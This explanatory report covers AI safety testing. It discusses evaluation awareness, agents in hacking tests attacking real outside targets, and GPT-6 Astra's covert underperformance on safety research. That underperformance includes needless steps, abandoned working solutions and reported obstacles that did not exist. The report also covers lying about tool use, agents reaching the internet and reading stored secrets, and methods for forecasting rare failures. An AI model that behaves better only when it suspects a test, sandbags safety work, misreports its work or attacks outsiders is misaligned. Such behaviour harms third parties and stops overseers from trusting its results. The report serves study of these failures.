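Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test. Some also ask the model afterwards what it thought the task was for. The measurements below use different tasks and definitions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Who measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, 2025 | Reasoning about being evaluated | o4-mini 0.9%, o3 2.3% |
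| Apollo Research, 2026 | The same, at the second-highest reasoning setting | GPT-5.5 27.7%, GPT-6 Astra 41.1% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Signs of awareness in simulated versions of its staff's coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%, GPT-6 Astra 9.6% |
| AISI, 2026 | Suspicion of an alignment test in simulated hacking exercises | Claude Mythos 5: 2% unprompted, 45% when asked afterwards |

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When Apollo Research let Astra reason for as long as possible, the rate of these signs rose to 50.6 percent. The rates in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks are much lower, probably because the tasks began as real work. Even there, Astra was more than three times as likely as its predecessor to show signs of suspicion.

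How often a model appears to recognise a test can depend on how researchers measure it. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test unprompted in one run in 50, but when researchers asked about the purpose of the task, it gave that answer nearly half the time. The second figure may be too high because the question could have suggested the idea, and the first may be too low because the model could have had information pointing to a test without writing it down.

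Counting written remarks also becomes less reliable as models write less. OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought are often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and leave out more of what a monitor would need. Researchers can instead train a simple detector on the network's internal signals, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that such detectors may respond to a prompt's format rather than to whether it is a test.

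Models can learn to reason about how a task is scored or supervised without developers training them to do so. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models did this increasingly often during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. The increase appeared in games as well as in tests of alignment. This makes sense if a model earns a higher score by working out what the scorer rewards.

Training against misconduct can also make a model more aware of being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions such as lying and sabotage, which cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 percent. After the training, the share of samples in which the model reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. Apollo Research said that this awareness might explain part of the drop in covert actions.

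It can hardly explain most of it if those percentages are close to the truth, since about 95 percent of o3's samples contained no mention of a test. Similar arithmetic applies to the false labels. Suppose that Astra was as prone to cheating as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it failed to recognise the test, and never cheated when it did recognise it. To bring the rate down from 36 percent to 0.17 percent, it would have had to recognise the test in

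1 − 0.0017 / 0.36 ≈ 99.5%

of runs. Apollo Research saw written signs in 41 to 51 percent of its samples. Awareness could account for the whole improvement only if Astra also recognised nearly all the other tests without mentioning it. That is possible, and nobody can rule it out by reading the chain of thought, but it is a strong assumption.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment. The model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator did not consider the results reliable.

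### Changing what a model believes

If a model behaves differently in runs where it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that the suspicion caused the difference. Those runs may differ in other ways, for instance because the scenario was less convincing. A better method is to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

The simplest way to influence whether a model treats a prompt as a test is to tell it whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to include a marker in its output when it was responding to a test. Adding a line to its instructions saying that this was an evaluation made the marker more frequent on every set of prompts, while a line saying that it was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling the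 model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model that is already in use.

Activation steering also shifted the behaviour, but less than the added lines did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), in which steering made a model that recognised tests behave more as it would in use. Such experiments show that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can change its behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how large this effect is in commercial models, because researchers had trained the models they studied to react to tests.

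The figures for Claude Opus 4 illustrate what is at stake. If a share *a* of runs involves a model that thinks it is in a test, the misconduct rate that a tester sees is

*a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it thinks the setting is real)

At misconduct rates of 6.5 percent when a model suspects a test and 55.1 percent when it does not, a tester would see misconduct in 50 percent of runs if the model suspected a test one time in ten, and in 26 percent if it suspected one six times in ten. The model would seem twice as safe, but it would only have become better at noticing tests.

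Believing that a setting is artificial can also make a model behave worse. It might attack a target because it thinks the target is simulated and nobody can get hurt, in which case a simulated test would exaggerate the danger. This explanation seemed plausible for one incident in AISI's July tests, because Claude Mythos 5 referred to real people as "personas" while it was attacking a software project.

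Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by going back to the moment before the model submitted its malicious code. They took the condensed record of its work and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they ran the model from that point 25 times for each number of additions, in a simulation with no connection to the outside world.

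With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked separately whether an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue its task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after they added a section telling it not to. The belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore does not look like the main cause of the attack.

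Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that it would hurt real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this mismatch between answers and behaviour depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, all from Anthropic.

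Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers now have such files. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, although that was the correct year. Every reason the researchers classed as invalid supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that help to finish a task, but they could not confirm this because they had no access to the details of that training.

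These results count against tests that consist of questions. A developer who had asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would usually have received a reassuring answer, and the model would have attacked anyway. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not measure this difference between what a model knows and what it does.

### One test, eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. In each exercise, earlier attempts had failed and outsiders looked like tempting targets. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

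| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The behaviour was clearly not limited to one model or one developer, but the figures for individual models are harder to interpret. Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for each of the others. Astra may have attacked because it had detected that nothing was real, so its figure of 32 percent could be too high.

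The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so their low rates could make them look safer than they are. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot be confident that better alignment caused the decline. By the same arithmetic as for the false labels, recognition alone would explain the fall from 60 percent to 0.3 percent only if Mythos 5.1 recognised about 99.5 percent of the exercises as tests. Alignment therefore probably did improve, but by an unknown amount.

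GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but for a different reason. In its reasoning, it mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason for not going through with an attack, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did when they stopped. Opus 5.5, which also scored zero, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate might therefore rise if an attack became easier or the model became more capable.

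Astra had done much better on a test that OpenAI designed itself. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none.

Astra attacked outsiders in about a third of runs in AISI's exercises, which involved very hard hacking tasks. OpenAI's test also involved very hard hacking tasks, but a developer who had only that result might have concluded that Astra stays within its limits when such a task is too hard. The two tests differed in the forbidden target, how the instructions described the limits and how real the setting looked, and it is unclear which difference mattered. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it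 to say that finding no failures does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

### Worse work on safety research

Staff at OpenAI discovered another problem with Astra through ordinary use. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, they first noticed on 20 August 2026 that the model was doing poor work on safety research without admitting it. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, on sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

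OpenAI described the follow-up in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November. The researchers created pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. They used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work the model had done.

Astra completed about 10 percent of the items when the work looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was essentially the same in both cases. The researchers then removed some of Astra's runs to see what accounted for the gap.

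| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt was thus closely associated with the gap, even where the model never wrote that it would hold back. This does not prove that the doubt caused the poor work, because removing those runs may also have removed the most sensitive tasks. But another result also suggests that it did. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, who said that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger. Williams thought the model probably found the tasks suspect but did not want to refuse openly.

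Safety research often involves work that looks harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor so that the monitor can be improved. Hobbhahn also thought that such tasks resemble the requests that models learn to refuse. The researcher Neel Nanda replied to a similar explanation that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, saw the surprise as the problem, because it showed how little developers know about what goes on inside their models.

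OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was following a plan to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, one of the automatic scorers had, in certain tests, given a higher score for quietly doing only part of the job than for refusing or doing all of it. OpenAI could not establish whether this was the cause.

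In this episode, the model looked better in tests than in use. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its system card reported that AISI had found no sabotage of safety research and very few refusals in its own simulations. OpenAI's staff had run into the problem two weeks earlier. Poor work is easy to mistake for lack of ability, especially on tasks so hard that the model completes only a sixth of the items under the better conditions. The matched pairs exposed the problem because they held difficulty constant, the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues had found missing from earlier studies.

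OpenAI also searched its employees' everyday coding sessions. Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of requests about safety and alignment, compared with 0.11 percent of requests about capabilities. It expressed ethical doubt in 7.9 percent of the safety and alignment requests and 2.9 percent of the capabilities requests. The figures for withholding help are probably too low, because in the experiment most of the gap remained after the researchers removed every run with a stated decision to do so.

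The finding also affects tests of capability, which are accurate only if the model performs as well as it can. A developer who measured Astra's skill only on the tasks with a safety label would have underestimated it by nearly 40 percent. If a model underperformed in the same way on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

### From a test result to a prediction

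The errors do not cancel out, because different features of a test cause them.

| How the test differs from use | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The usual safeguards or instructions are missing | Looks worse than use |
| The designers have removed the acceptable ways to succeed | Looks worse than ordinary use |
| The model misbehaves because it thinks nobody can get hurt | Looks worse than use |
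| The model behaves well because it suspects a test of its conduct | Looks better than use |
| The test is shorter or tidier than real work | Looks better than use |
| The model quietly does less than it can | Looks less capable than it is |

The safest conclusion is that a model which does something harmful in a test is able to do it, and will sometimes do it under similar conditions. A developer should not dismiss the result because the model said that the setting was fake, since models also say this about real settings. OpenAI examined a sample of its staff's real coding sessions with several models and found signs in 0.76 percent of them that the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

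A test that finds no misconduct is good evidence only about the conditions tested, and only if the model was capable of the misconduct and did not recognise the test. The evidence is stronger if the model still behaves well after researchers use instructions or steering to reduce its suspicion, and if its stated reason for refraining is the harm involved rather than some obstacle. Even these checks leave some doubt, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

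Tests are often more reliable for comparing how often two models misbehave than for estimating how often either will misbehave in use, because a contrived scenario is equally contrived for both. The comparison is misleading when one model is much better than the other at recognising tests, as newer models tend to be. A developer comparing a new model with an old one is therefore likely to see some apparent progress even if behaviour in use has not improved.

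Mythos 5's 60 percent and the percentages from Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents are not rates for everyday use. To predict how often customers' agents will do harm, a developer also needs to know what people actually ask those agents to do.

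## Whether rare failures can be forecast

Even if a developer tests its agents on a fair sample of the tasks people will give them, and the agents cannot tell they are being tested, the tests can miss rare failures. Twenty tests will usually expose an agent that fails one task in five, but they will almost never find a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. In a product that handles ten million tasks a day, that failure would happen about 100 times a day.

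### What a clean record allows

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the rate that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

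*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. An agent that does ten million tasks a day could therefore fail 3,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

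The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the people or programs checking the results catch only half the failures, the limit doubles.

### Three intrusions in 141,006 runs

Finding a few failures does not remove the uncertainty. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. If intrusions are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *λ*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

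e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

The 95 percent interval for *λ* runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If *λ* were below 0.62, three or more intrusions would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were above 8.77, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both limits by the 141,006 runs gives a range of 0.4 to 6.2 intrusions per 100,000 runs, so the upper limit is 14 times the lower one.

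Even that range is too narrow, because the runs were not all independent. Four of the six runs behind the intrusions were attacks on the same company in the same test. Counting runs instead of intrusions would double the rate without adding much evidence.

The rate depends even more on which runs are counted. Dividing the four intrusions now known by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later, wider search gives about one in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the first figure. The first figure covers tests in which the model might have reached the internet, while the second includes much training and testing unrelated to hacking. Yet in Anthropic's simulation of the summer's incidents, Claude Mythos 5's rate of severe harm was 82 percent.

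To turn such figures into a rate for everyday use, a developer has to know how common each set of conditions is:

rate in use = sum of P(conditions) × P(harm | conditions)

Anthropic says it does not know how often conditions as bad as those in the simulation arise. If they arose in one task in a million, they would lead to about eight harmful runs in every ten million tasks, compared with about 820 if they arose in one task in 10,000.

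### Ten bad runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute's July test looks like an easier case, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is a rate of about 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs are treated as independent.

But the runs affected one another. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts and other material, and that later agents found and used them. One bad run could therefore make another more likely. If a single run had set off all the others, the test would contain only one independent failure, and the interval would be about 0.02 to 4.5 percent. The number of independent failures is probably somewhere between one and 10, but the count alone is not enough to determine it.

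The total also combines models with very different results. Mythos 5 had nine bad runs out of 43, GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, and the other five models had none in 44 runs between them. The average over all seven therefore can't be used as a forecast for any one of them. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Whether agents fail independently also matters once they are in use. An average of 3,000 failures a day could mean about 3,000 every day, or none for a year and then 1.1 million in one day, after a faulty update or a message that spreads from agent to agent. A company might cope easily with the first pattern but be overwhelmed by the second.

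### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A prompt that got a harmless answer may have had a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful one, or a one-in-a-billion chance, and a developer who knows which can learn something from a test that produced no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet appeared.

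Their method has five steps:

1. Take a sample of *m* queries and estimate each one's "elicitation probability" *p*, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About one query in *m* scores as high as the top one, two in *m* as high as the second, and so on.
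4. Plot the scores against the logarithms of those fractions and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to one query in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight.

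Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent for the query that is ten times rarer is two thirds the size. A straight line on the plot means that the exponent shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

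| How rare the query is | Chance of a dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| One in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

Even if the developer has seen no dangerous answers, it can expect a million users to find at least one query that produces a dangerous answer about once in every 15 tries.

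Many harmless-looking queries can also add up. If each of *n* queries has its own probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, this comes to 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used a small part of them as the test and compared the forecast with the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. This fell to 72 percent over a wider range of settings, including tests of only 100 queries. The average error in those settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too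 low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Choosing an option is also very different from acting on it. Claude Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about an attack and then carried it out.

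The first step in forecasting, measuring the probability of a failure, is hardest for agents. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific answer, which a computer can calculate directly from the network. An agent may do harm in many ways after hundreds of actions, so the developer has to estimate the probability by running the same task repeatedly. A hundred runs will usually miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, and each run may take hours.

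### When the line bends

The forecast also depends on the test queries resembling the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and extrapolated at most a thousandfold. They did not study attackers who change tactics after a refusal, or customers who find new uses for a model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these conditions fail. It separates the assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the test data from the assumption that the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If one query in a hundred million belongs to a dangerous kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion queries in use will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary queries and can greatly underestimate the risk of failure. A better way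 of fitting the line will not help if the ordinary queries carry no information about the dangerous ones.

They tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. It was about 60 times too low in one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error. Jones and colleagues had used a model to write their queries, and real users may produce stranger extremes than a model does.

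Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60, and on the toxic prompts a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three. However, in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, an early version of the training made the forecast more accurate while raising the highest chance of a leak from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The researchers added a constraint to prevent this. Their largest model had 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on leading models.

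Other researchers have tried to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model that misbehaves often. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10 percent of the time, and the original model is a million times less likely to give it, the original's probability is one in ten million. Researchers can estimate this without generating ten million answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not need an unsafe model. They repeatedly shift computing effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for the rare failure, and correct for this when they calculate the probability.

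These methods tell us more than a search that stops at the first failure, because finding a failure does not show how probable it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. But even a precise probability of failure for one query does not show how often people will send queries like it. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Cohen and colleagues gave a similar warning about giving an agent a real chance to escape.

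### Replaying real conversations

A developer whose product is already in use can test a new model on real users' queries, which are better than any a test writer could produce. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. An AI grader then checks the new answers for misconduct, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

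The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The table compares forecast and observed rates, in cases per 100,000 answers, for six of the 20 kinds of misconduct that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting what work it had finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
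| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Content about violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, also roughly tripled. The replay had predicted a steep fall, and its forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

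That was the worst miss for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. The replays also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in forbidden content over three releases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 took much less work than replaying and was more accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for replaying. Replaying was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where behaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most want to know about these cases, but nobody can identify them before release.

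The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still genuine predictions. However, OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

Much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference had to come from the simulation. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replays also avoid much of the problem of evaluation awareness. When a model was asked to sort conversations, it classed 5.1 percent of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real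 conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their commands change files and websites. Letting an unreleased agent repeat those commands on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff and had another model make up the results of the commands, using the original session and a copy of the code as a guide. A model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one was right only about half the time, no better than chance. This shows that the simulation was realistic, but not that it can correctly forecast how a new agent will behave. The sessions were also ordinary coding work, unlike the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

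Outsiders can make similar estimates from public data, though less accurately. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of their estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, even though the conversations were two to three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misconduct most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, so outside testers have less information about agents than about other systems, even though agents can do the most damage.

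### Surprise from new capabilities

Replaying last month's conversations can predict failures only if next month's are similar. A more capable model may do things its predecessor could not, and people will then ask for them. A dispute began in 2022 over whether developers can predict such abilities.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described how a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger networks, more data and more computing power. Developers can forecast this curve before training, but a model's skill at a particular task may not follow it. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights could hardly do three-digit addition. The version with 13 billion got about 8 percent of the answers right, and the version with 175 billion got about 80 percent.

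*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This was alarming for safety testing because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and only a perfect answer counts. The model's score is then *p*¹⁰.

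| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the first column but seems to acquire an ability suddenly in the second. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

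This is a strong criticism of the claim that the abilities were unpredictable in principle. It is less reassuring about harm, which is often all-or-nothing itself. If a break-in takes ten steps, an agent that manages each step half the time completes about one attempt in 1,000, while an agent that manages each step nine times in ten completes about one in three. A tester who records only completed break-ins would see almost none from the first agent, so the danger from the second would seem sudden. Recording how far each attempt gets would show the danger growing, for the same reason that Jones and colleagues learn more from probabilities than from passes.

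Later work partly supports both sides. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models stayed at the level of guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. The scoring method therefore does not explain every jump. But Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), used results from many weaker models to predict several abilities that others had called emergent. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this let them predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

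All of these methods need a test for the ability being forecast. They can help a developer estimate when a model will pass a known hacking test, but they cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Forecasting an ability also does not establish what an agent will do with it. AISI was measuring its agents' hacking ability when they unexpectedly targeted outsiders.

### How far a forecast can be trusted

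Developers can now forecast common faults in chatbots fairly well. They can usually estimate a fault's rate to within a factor of a few if it appears more than about once in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the lower limit of its replays. For rarer faults, extrapolation may get within a factor of ten if the test includes the right kinds of query. There is much less evidence about agents, and hardly any about agents that influence one another.

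A gradual release can supply some of the missing evidence. If a developer gives a new agent 1 percent of its ten million daily tasks, the agent completes three million in a month. By the rule of three, a month without a failure would put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, or ten failures a day at full scale. The tasks are real, so the estimate needs no adjustment for the difference between tests and use, but the first customers bear the risk. The method suits failures such as wrong refunds and deleted files, which people notice and can often put right.

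It is unsuitable for a failure that nobody could undo, because even one would be too many. Testing alone cannot provide much assurance against such a failure either. Showing that it happens less than once in a billion tasks would take three billion independent tests without a failure. At ten million tasks a day, a rate of one in a billion would still mean one failure every 100 days.

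## Whether harm can be prevented when it was not predicted

Since testing cannot rule out very rare failures, preventing serious harm depends on stopping an agent in time or limiting what it can damage. In the summer of 2026, people did this more than once without having predicted the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face cut off intruders in its systems a week before it learned that they were OpenAI's agents. When an agent in a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) submitted malicious code to a public software project, the maintainer rejected it. AISI also reports that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside a closed environment.

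These were ordinary precautions against human attackers, and they worked against agents too, but AISI was not very reassured. It says that in several cases they only narrowly worked, because someone was vigilant, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### How long it took to notice

The organisations running the agents took anything from minutes to months to notice what was happening.

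| Incident | Time from first harmful action to discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, for Hugging Face | About 2 days | Its own defences |
| The same break-in, for OpenAI | 8 days | A security alert about a different break-in |
| AISI's hacking test, July | About 3 days | A security alert about unusual network traffic |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest case in April | About 3 months | A search of old records |
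| Anthropic's tests, January | About 7 months | A further review of old records |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet, September | Within 18 minutes | Staff on call |

AISI staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of receiving an alert, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, three days before the alert.

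OpenAI was slow to act even after its alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert went off at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Agents began reading the company's 956 stored secrets at 14:43, so some of the damage to OpenAI's own network happened after the alert.

How long a company can wait to respond depends on how fast the harm happens. At Hugging Face, agents gained administrator-level access almost 13 hours after running their first commands, so a defender who reacted within an hour could have prevented most of the damage. Replit's agent could delete a database faster than a person can read an alert. For harm that quick, a company needs a barrier set up beforehand or a way to undo the damage, as safety engineers recommend.

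### What people do with an alert

OpenAI has examined what its existing safeguards would have done during the July attack. Customers using its coding agent can switch on a review system, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. The second model can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this system on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

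This is good evidence that known practice could have prevented the harm. OpenAI already offered the system to customers but had not used it in the hacking tests.

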